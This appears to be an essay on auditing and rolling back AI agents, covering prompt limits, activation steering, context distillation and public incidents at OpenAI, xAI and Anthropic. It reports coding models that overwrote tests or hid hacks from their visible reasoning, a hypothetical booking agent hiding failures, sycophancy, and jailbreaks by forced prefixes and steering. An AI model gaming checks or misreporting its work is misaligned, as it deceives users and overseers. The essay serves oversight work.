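A company could improve its booking agent only by editing prompts and code, and have someone review each edit. The agent would still run on a model whose weights nobody can read. Reviewing the edits only checks what changed, so it can miss anything the model did from the start, such as a tendency to gloss over errors. How much that matters depends on how much of the agent's behavior comes from the model rather than from its prompts and code.

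### One opening word in two models

One way to measure how much of an agent's behavior comes from its text is to change the model and the text one at a time. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) reports figures that allow this comparison. The researchers gave several chat models 572 harmful requests, first normally and then forcing each reply to begin with the word "Here". A reply that starts with "Here" tends to continue with "is an example" of whatever the user asked for. Two of the models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version that other researchers had trained further to resist harmful behavior. The table gives the share of requests that each model did not refuse.

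| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The same model after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reply | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Reply forced to begin with "Here" | 92.8% | 0.0% |

The same word added 89 percentage points in one model and nothing in the other, so how much of the behavior comes from the text depends on the model. An auditor who compared the two models only on normal replies would have thought them nearly identical. The 92.8% success rate may be too high, because Mishra and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A forced opening is also unusual, but *Masked Erosion* found a similar difference with ordinary instructions, when prompts that were safe with DeepSeek led a weaker model to misuse credentials.

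Sometimes changing the model or the prompt makes little difference. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tested combinations of several models and prompts on a transcript-scoring task and divided the errors among their possible sources. The choice of model or prompt usually had a small effect, though a prompt occasionally caused a large error. Much of the error depended on the transcript and persisted across models and prompts. If agents share faults like these, an auditor won't find them by comparing prompts or models.

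Agent code can greatly affect what an agent can do. The self-rewriting agent that Zhang and colleagues studied more than doubled its score without any change to the model's weights. But that score measures skill, and an auditor also wants to know whether the agent will be honest about a failed booking. Better code doesn't make it easier to understand how the model contributes to that honesty.

### What text may be unable to carry

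In two of the three settings in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, but they expect better optimizers to close some of the gap.

A prompt can also hold much less information than an adapter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens can carry at most about 31,000 bits. The booking adapter's 33,554,432 bytes hold 268 million bits, about 8,600 times as many. The adapter doesn't necessarily change the agent's behavior 8,600 times as much, because many of its bits may have no useful effect and a short instruction can draw on whatever the model learned in training.

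*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves several limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens. One follows from counting. Probabilities add up to 1, so for any question, a prompt can make at most two answers at least 50% likely. There are vastly more possible 20-token answers than 10-token prompts, so nearly all of those answers have no 10-token prompt that makes them that likely. However, nearly all of them are gibberish that no company would want.

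Other limits depend on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. If the reply is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little influence on the later part of the reply. If the prompt is much longer than the reply, the question tends to have little influence on the reply, and an answer that is likely for one question becomes about as likely for any other question with the same length and final token. Yu and colleagues contrast this with training, where more data and more parameters usually help. They also show that, for some sets of questions, no fixed model can solve every possible task with a prompt of reasonable length. But the theorems show only that the length problems appear at some lengths, without giving those lengths for any particular model. In at least some models, prompts that grow in proportion to the reply can avoid both problems.

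Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. When an optimizer falls short of RL, it may have missed a good enough prompt.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) has a simple example of something a prompt can't change. A model learns to predict flips of coins whose biases vary, with every bias equally common. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the chance of heads is

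(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose a developer wants to use this model only on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the right estimate is just under 80%, but the model estimates 11/12, or about 92%. Example flips in the prompt only add to h and n, so a long enough run of heads will still push the estimate above 80%. Training can change the rule itself. In the paper's experiments, even soft prompts could not fully adapt the model to two coins.

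Language models have learned many more rules than this one, and a prompt can often bring out a suitable one, but not if the model has none. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves the same limit with a training set of two examples. The model in the proof can't memorize both with a soft prompt of any length, but could if some of its weights changed. Researchers still disagree about why trained prefixes, a form of soft prompt, are limited in practice. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), the popular explanation is that prefixes can't change which parts of the input a model attends to, but in the paper's experiments they changed this considerably and still performed badly.

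### Internal states that no prompt reproduces

The main result of Mishra and colleagues concerns activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. To get the vector, researchers often average the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Removing a "refusal" vector, for example, can make a chat model answer harmful requests. At each token i, steering replaces the normal activation with

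r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₍<ᵢ₎, sᵢ; Θ) + λv,

where F is the model's usual calculation from the earlier activations and the current token sᵢ, Θ is the weights, v is the vector, and λ sets its strength. Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could put the unsteered model in the same state, and proved that almost surely none can.

The proof uses the fact that prompts are discrete strings of tokens, while activations can vary continuously. Prompts can therefore produce almost none of the points in the space of possible activations, and adding a vector to an activation moves it, with probability 1, to a point that no prompt produces. Someone could choose a vector to make one steered activation match another prompt's, but the two would almost surely differ again at the next token.

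The theorem assumes that the model uses smooth functions, that its weights started out random and went through a finite number of training steps, and that the contrasting prompts vary in length and wording. It leaves out quantization, the rounding of numbers that makes models cheaper to run. It also covers only exact matches, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. It holds even for a vector too small to ever change a word of the output.

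The experiments are more informative because they measured how far apart the activations were. Mishra and colleagues used three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and steered them with a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector on ten prompts each. They then tried several ways of finding a matching prompt:

- **Trying every token.** This recovered the original prompts from normal activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt again, and the model responded to that normally.
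- **Adding examples.** The researchers put up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, a small Llama model became much more likely to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.
- **Using GEPA.** In preliminary tests, it typically wrote prompts that quoted part of the steered reply and asked the model to continue. In the published example, the model still refused.
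- **Asking for a copy.** The small Llama model copied a steered reply word for word, but its activations still didn't match.

The copying test shows that different internal states can produce the same text. On most of the models, forcing a reply to begin with "Here" worked nearly as often as steering. A prompt may therefore produce the same behavior as steering through different internal states, so an auditor shouldn't take the theorem as proof that no prompt can produce a steered behavior.

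Mishra and colleagues trained no models, so their experiments are not direct evidence about weight updates. The theorem does apply to one very simple update, adding a bias term to a layer, because that is equivalent to adding the same vector at every token. For other updates, an auditor would want to know whether a prompt can reproduce the behavior closely enough to describe it, and the theorem doesn't address that. SALVE's difficulty with steered teachers is better evidence that some internal changes are hard to put into words.

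Testing an agent only through text can miss harmful behavior that its model is still capable of. The further-trained Llama model refused every harmful request, with or without "Here", but steering made it comply with 91% of them. A later change to its weights could perhaps have the same effect, so a clean result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

### What Habryka predicted and how Christiano replied

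In 2023, Christiano argued that agents built from comprehensible parts were unusually safe. Habryka doubted that agents would continue to be built that way. He pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work and that dividing tasks into readable steps helped the models of the time with almost nothing. He expected the fastest progress to come from end-to-end training, which rewards a model for completing whole tasks in complicated environments and lets it find its own methods. He thought the resulting agents would not be "particularly easy to audit or align." He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models learned to do the same work internally, but he was less sure that agents trained this way would write less readable code.

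Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in writing, and that they had learned this almost entirely by copying people. He expected the gap between immediate answers and answers that used reasoning, tools or decomposition to keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among model calls that each saw only part of it would help about as much as chain of thought. He thought end-to-end optimization would make at most a marginal difference, and that even models trained that way would use tools made for people and reasoning steps that looked comprehensible. He conceded that reasoning would become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because models would learn to answer them without it.

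Another commenter mentioned Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose performance depended on several parts of its program. Habryka agreed that this was a good example but wondered whether people wrote such elaborate programs only because they couldn't train the models themselves. He guessed that OpenAI would do a lot of RL and then add a simpler program that mattered less.

### How the predictions have fared

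Habryka was right about the growth of RL. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), major model families began to include RL in their standard training after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. Companies probably wouldn't do this for a small gain, so Christiano seems to have underestimated RL.

Two papers also support Habryka's worry about auditing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) summarizes reports of RL-trained coding models that overwrote tests, altered scoring functions or ended programs early to pass. In the coding experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), submitted code contained a hack that the visible reasoning left out or presented as legitimate. An auditor who trusted the reasoning would have missed the hack but could have found it by reading the code, which somewhat supports Christiano's view that readable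 outputs are useful.

Christiano also predicted the form of agents more accurately. Today's agents mostly reason in ordinary language and work with files, search tools and command lines made for people. RL training, which Habryka predicted, taught DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning before answering, and so helped widen the gap Christiano predicted.

Developers have also put more of what agents learn into text, as in Claude Code's memory files, machine-written agent programs, and the prompt rewriting introduced in *GEPA*. The improvement in Zhang and colleagues' agent is evidence against Habryka's guess that the program would matter little, although a stronger model might have needed less help from its program. Developers are also starting to combine prompt optimization with weight updates. *RLPE* (2026), for example, uses RL to teach language models to write prompts.

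So far, Habryka has been more accurate about how developers would train models, and Christiano about how the agents would work. An auditor in 2026 has more text to read than one in 2023, but the model has also learned more from RL, and the text doesn't record what it learned.

### How a reviewed prompt becomes a weight update

In the same discussion, Christiano proposed using chain of thought and decomposition to improve a model's performance, then training the model on the results. Something similar can happen to a prompt. In context distillation, a developer trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with it:

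1. The original model handles many inputs with the prompt in place, and the developer saves its responses.
2. The developer removes the prompt from the saved records and trains the model to give the same responses.
3. The trained model replaces the original, and the agent runs without the prompt.

If s is the prompt, θ₀ the original weights and θ the new ones, the training tries to minimize

E_x [ KL( p(·|x, s; θ₀) ‖ p(·|x; θ) ) ],

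the average divergence between the prompted original and the unprompted new model.

Developers have a practical reason to do this, because a long prompt adds to the cost of every call. A reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggested it for long sanitized prompts, and also mentioned storing the model's calculations for the prompt and reusing them. Reusing them also saves computing power, and it keeps the prompt as text that people can read and edit.

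Distillation turns the reviewed text into a weight update that nobody has checked. Suppose the booking agent's prompt makes it admit 95% of failed bookings, but the distilled model admits only 50%. If 2% of bookings fail, the difference adds only 0.01 to the average divergence, so the developer could easily overlook it in the training results. Any part of a hack that the sanitizer missed would also pass into the weights, where no one could find it by rereading the prompt.

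A prompt used during training can affect an agent's behavior even if the finished agent never sees it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructing models to misbehave during training can make them behave better once the instruction is removed. An auditor who had only the training responses, without that instruction, could predict the wrong effect.

To preserve the audit trail, a developer could keep the reviewed prompt, the original model, all the training inputs and responses, and any instructions present during training. The developer should also test the prompted original and the distilled model on the same inputs, with extra cases for each rule in the prompt. In this example, a test with 200 failed bookings would show the original admitting the failure in about 190 cases and the distilled model in about 100. The test should also include inputs the prompt doesn't cover, since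 training may have changed behavior there too.

These records also help when the company's policy changes, because the developer can edit the saved prompt and distill it again. Giving the distilled model a new instruction would be quicker, but the instruction might conflict with an old rule in the weights. A reviewer who read only the new instruction would not see the conflict.

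## Undoing a bad change

Suppose the travel company discovers on Friday that its booking agent has been hiding failed bookings since an update on Monday. "Rolling back" the update may mean any of three things. Engineers can restore the version from before Monday, or remove only the part of the update that causes the hiding and keep the rest, which may have made the agent better at changing travel dates. They can also repair what the agent did during the week, starting with the customers who believe they have tickets.

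Restoring an old version is about equally easy for prompts, code and weights if someone kept a copy. How hard it is to repair any damage depends mostly on what the agent did, and hardly at all on where the change was stored. The main advantage of text is that part of a change is easier to remove, because an engineer can delete one line and run the necessary tests on the agent the same day.

### Restoring an earlier version

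*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) argues that a weight update is reversible only if it stays separate from the original weights. Detaching an adapter restores the original model to within numerical precision. If training overwrites the original weights, no general procedure can recover the old behavior from the new weights alone, so the developer needs a saved copy or must retrain.

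Konduru measures how much of the old behavior comes back with a recoverability factor,

RF = 1 − D(f₀ ‖ f_rec) / D(f₀ ‖ f_adapt),

where f₀ is the original model, f_adapt is the model after the update, f_rec is the model after the attempted reversal, and D is the average KL divergence between their outputs. An RF of 1 means complete recovery. Suppose the booking agent used to admit 95% of failed bookings, the update reduced this to 50%, and some corrective training raised it to 90%. For failed bookings, the two divergences are about 0.017 and 0.495, so RF is about 0.97. That sounds like an almost complete recovery, but the agent now hides 10% of failures, twice as many as it originally did. Konduru gives RF a range from 0 to 1, though a repair that took the agent further from its old behavior than the update had would make it negative.

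If the old version was saved, undoing a change to weights is nearly as easy as undoing a change to text. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is far more than a prompt but still cheap to store. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users in August 2025, after removing it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out. Text also needs a saved copy, because a prompt is lost if someone overwrites it without keeping the old version.

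### Three public reversals

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published an account of a bad change and how they undid it. Outsiders can check only parts of these accounts.

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude Code, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Weights, after several changes to training | Old instructions that a code update added to the prompt | One new line in the system prompt |
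| How the company noticed | Early usage and user feedback | Offensive replies in public | User complaints, then broader tests |
| How it looked for the cause | Reviewed the training changes | Removed instructions and tested again | Removed lines and tested again |
| Time to reversal | About 3 days to a prompt patch, 5 to a full rollback | 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off | 4 days |
| What went with it | Other improvements in the same update | The bot's replies on X, while it was off | Whatever the line saved in length |

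OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes to training, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a model that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the test scores were good and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's deployment process had no test for sycophancy.

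OpenAI edited the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

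The system prompt may have contributed as well. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison used leaked copies to show what OpenAI had edited. The earlier prompt included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference." Willison also quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's later account concentrates on training and doesn't measure the effects of the prompt and the training changes separately, so readers can't tell how much each mattered. OpenAI restored the whole model, so it didn't have to separate the two causes first, but users presumably lost the improvements in memory and in science and math that its release notes had announced for the same update.

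In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on X, began to post extremist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code had unexpectedly added retired instructions. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system to see what changes. xAI blamed three lines in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The others were about matching the tone of a post and replying in an engaging way, like a human. A reviewer might have flagged the first line, but the other two look like ordinary style rules. xAI removed all the retired code, not just the three lines.

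Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the smallest change of the three, a prompt line that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in its final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic added the line because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, and found no problem in several weeks of testing. When it later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the line hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes.

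Two earlier changes to Claude Code took longer to undo. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed this on April 7, after users complained. On March 26 it released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it was doing things. Several human and automated code reviews had missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

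A fault in readable code lasted 15 days, while OpenAI took about five days to reverse a change to weights. Three companies are too few for a general comparison, but in these cases most of the delay came from noticing and diagnosing the problem. Restoring the old version took about a day at most. Anthropic's three changes were also harder to identify because they affected different users at different times, which made them look like a vague general decline.

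### Deleting one line at a time

xAI and Anthropic could both look for the cause by deleting lines, because each test needed only an edited prompt. The search is harder when more than one line is responsible. Suppose the booking agent's update added ten lines to its prompt, and either line 3 ("Sound confident") or line 8 ("Do not dwell on technical problems") alone is enough to make the agent hide half of its failed bookings.

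| Version of the prompt | Failed bookings that the agent hides |
|---|---|
| All ten new lines | 50% |
| Without line 3 | 50% |
| Without line 8 | 50% |
| Without any one of the other eight | 50% |
| Without lines 3 and 8 | 5% |

An engineer who removed each line alone would run 10 tests and conclude that none of the lines was responsible. Removing every pair would take another 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 tests, one of which would reveal the cause. If each test covers 200 failed bookings, the 55 tests require 11,000 simulated conversations. Testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten lines would require over 200,000 simulated conversations.

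Adding each new line separately to the old prompt requires fewer tests. Ten tests are enough to identify lines 3 and 8. They would miss two lines that were harmful only together, but the first ten tests, which deleted one line at a time, would find those because deleting either line would stop the harm. Twenty tests are therefore enough for both cases. They would fail if lines 3 and 8 were harmful only together and the same were true of lines 5 and 9, because deleting any one line would leave at least one harmful pair in place.

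Small effects also take larger tests to detect. If an agent completes half of its tasks, its score on a 200-task test typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, so the test could easily miss a drop like the one Anthropic found.

Deleting a line can also undo something useful. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions to prompts changed how well models kept to an output format, used citations and followed instructions, and some of these measures improved while others got worse. An engineer who deletes a line to improve one measure should therefore check the others.

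The same search is possible for weights, but every test requires more training. To remove each of three changes from its GPT-4o update, alone and in pairs, OpenAI would have had to train six more models and run the behavioral tests on each, whereas editing a prompt six times takes a few minutes.

### Removing part of a weight update

A company can avoid retraining by detaching an adapter, but this removes everything the agent learned through it. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives LoRA adapters a middling rating for specificity because they adapt a model to a whole task without fine control over single behaviors. If the agent learned to change travel dates and to hide failures through the booking adapter, detaching it would remove both behaviors. Using a separate adapter for each skill would help only if the company had known in advance which behaviors it would want to remove.

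Another method is to subtract the unwanted behavior from the weights. The company trains a copy of the original model on conversations in which the agent hides failures, then takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's. This difference, τ, is called a task vector. The company then computes

θ_edited = θ − λτ,

where θ is the weights of the model it wants to correct and λ controls the strength of the subtraction. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the formula for a pretrained model and warns that a large λ can damage general abilities, and that the effects may differ between demographic groups.

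One reason for the damage is that the copy also learns useful things from the same conversations, such as how customers ask for flights and how the booking tool works, and subtracting τ removes some of that too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) compares several task vectors and subtracts only what is unique to the unwanted one. When the paper tested this method on toxicity, scores on other tasks fell more slowly as more vectors were compared, and comparing only two gave the worst results. A company would therefore need to have or train several models to remove one habit cleanly.

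Recent methods for removing a trait from a model's weights vary a lot in how much they damage its other abilities. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) finds directions in the weights without fine-tuning and subtracts them to suppress traits such as "evil" and a tendency to hallucinate. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, stayed within a point of the original in five of six settings and fell by 5.91 points in the sixth. A rival method that needed fine-tuning suppressed two traits very slightly better, but in some cases left a GSM8K score of just 0.30, apparently out of 100. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the training-free method. Still, an engineer who checked only whether the unwanted trait was gone would have considered both methods successful.

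Training a model to forget can also have side effects. According to *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), removing biology content may make a model worse at chemistry, for example, because the two subjects share internal representations. The paper proposes a model diffing method that looks for such effects without access to the training data. A method like this could suggest what to test after an attempted repair.

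Removing the cause and retraining is more thorough, but slow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which first became noticeable in GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option at the time that was defined by a system prompt, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

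OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to conversations without it. Deleting that prompt could not have removed the habit from the weights. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which still had the habit. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The post includes a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

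xAI also used a prompt to counter a model's tendency. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes. xAI added a line requiring answers based on "independent analysis", which Willison found in the published prompt. Such a patch takes effect quickly, but a later prompt edit can remove it, and anyone who runs the model without it may see the old behavior again.

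### When restoring the text isn't enough

A restored prompt may not work as it did before if the company has since replaced the model. Anthropic now wants changes meant for one model, such as its attempt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, to apply only to that model. If the travel company restores a prompt from before a model change, it runs a combination of prompt and model that nobody has tested. A company that rents its model may be unable to restore the old model as well, because the supplier can withdraw it.

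Old adapters have a similar problem. *ReLoRA* (2026) notes that attaching an old adapter directly to a new version of the base model may not account for how the model's changes interact with the adapter's. *ReLoRA* instead adapts the old adapter again, using the difference between the two base models. The result is a new weight update, which needs its own audit.

An agent's memory can also preserve a habit after its prompt has changed. During the bad week, the booking agent might have saved a note that customers prefer not to hear about technical problems. If the company restored Monday's prompt but kept the notes, the model would read that note again in the next conversation. Restoring Monday's notes as well would remove it, along with everything useful the agent had learned since, such as a customer's wheelchair request. To keep the useful notes, someone would have to review the new ones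 one by one, and the company could make the memory read-only so that the agent didn't rewrite them during the review.

Retired prompt text can come back through code, as it did with Grok. One of the deprecated instructions described Grok as "extremely skeptical", and Newsday had reported the same line in the prompt that xAI published in May 2025. An auditor who read only the current prompt file in July would not have known that other code was adding instructions. Recording the full text that the model receives at each call is safer.

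If an optimizer produced the change, restoring the old prompt doesn't fix the flawed score, and the optimizer may find the same exploit again. Teams sometimes revise the grader too, and Wahi recommends treating those revisions separately from changes to the agent. A restored agent might score lower than it did a month ago only because the grader has changed. Wahi also recommends that updates report any changes to the agent's tools or permissions. A rollback would have to reverse those changes too.

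### What version records contain

Software teams usually keep every version of their code, so a prompt stored with the code is easy to restore. The reason for a change is often harder to find. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the accompanying messages, some of which read only "Update prompts". The projects all had at least ten contributors and six months of active development, so they were probably better run than average. The data end in August 2024, and practices may have improved since.

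Many of these prompts were also split between several variables, which the program joined when it called the model. A diff of one variable would not show a reviewer the whole prompt, and restoring only that variable might leave it inconsistent with the others. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that prompt changes sometimes introduced logical inconsistencies.

Outsiders usually have even less information. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, but had to rely on leaked and reconstructed texts because companies rarely publish their prompts. When outsiders can read a prompt, they sometimes catch problems. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that the company reverted the change as soon as people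 pointed it out.

Records don't help if someone can bypass them. In May 2025 an unauthorized change made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review. It then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised further checks.

Anthropic responded to its own case by promising to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model, and to release riskier changes gradually. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* similarly recommends giving a new prompt 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and restoring the old one if results get worse. This works best for common faults that users dislike. If the booking agent has 2,000 conversations a day, two days at 10% would cover 400. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would have only a 33%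 chance of appearing among them, and a customer who had just received a false confirmation would have no reason to complain yet. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic model had a related weakness, since the users who tried it seemed to like it.

### Repairing what the agent did meanwhile

In this example, 2% of the 2,000 daily conversations include a failed booking, and the bad version hides half of those failures. After four days, about 80 customers would wrongly believe they had tickets. The company could find them by comparing the booking tool's error records with what the agent wrote, but only if it had kept both. It would need to do this check whether the fault came from a prompt, code or an adapter.

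Some effects are harder to trace. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model could not undo the effects of any advice people had already followed. Conversations from a bad version can also end up in training data. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it suspects that models learn such habits from earlier models' answers. The travel company should therefore keep that week's conversations out of future training, or at least mark which version of the agent produced them.

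Other agents can also find what a bad version published. A week after xAI switched off Grok's replies, the company reported a new problem with Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the viral posts in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".
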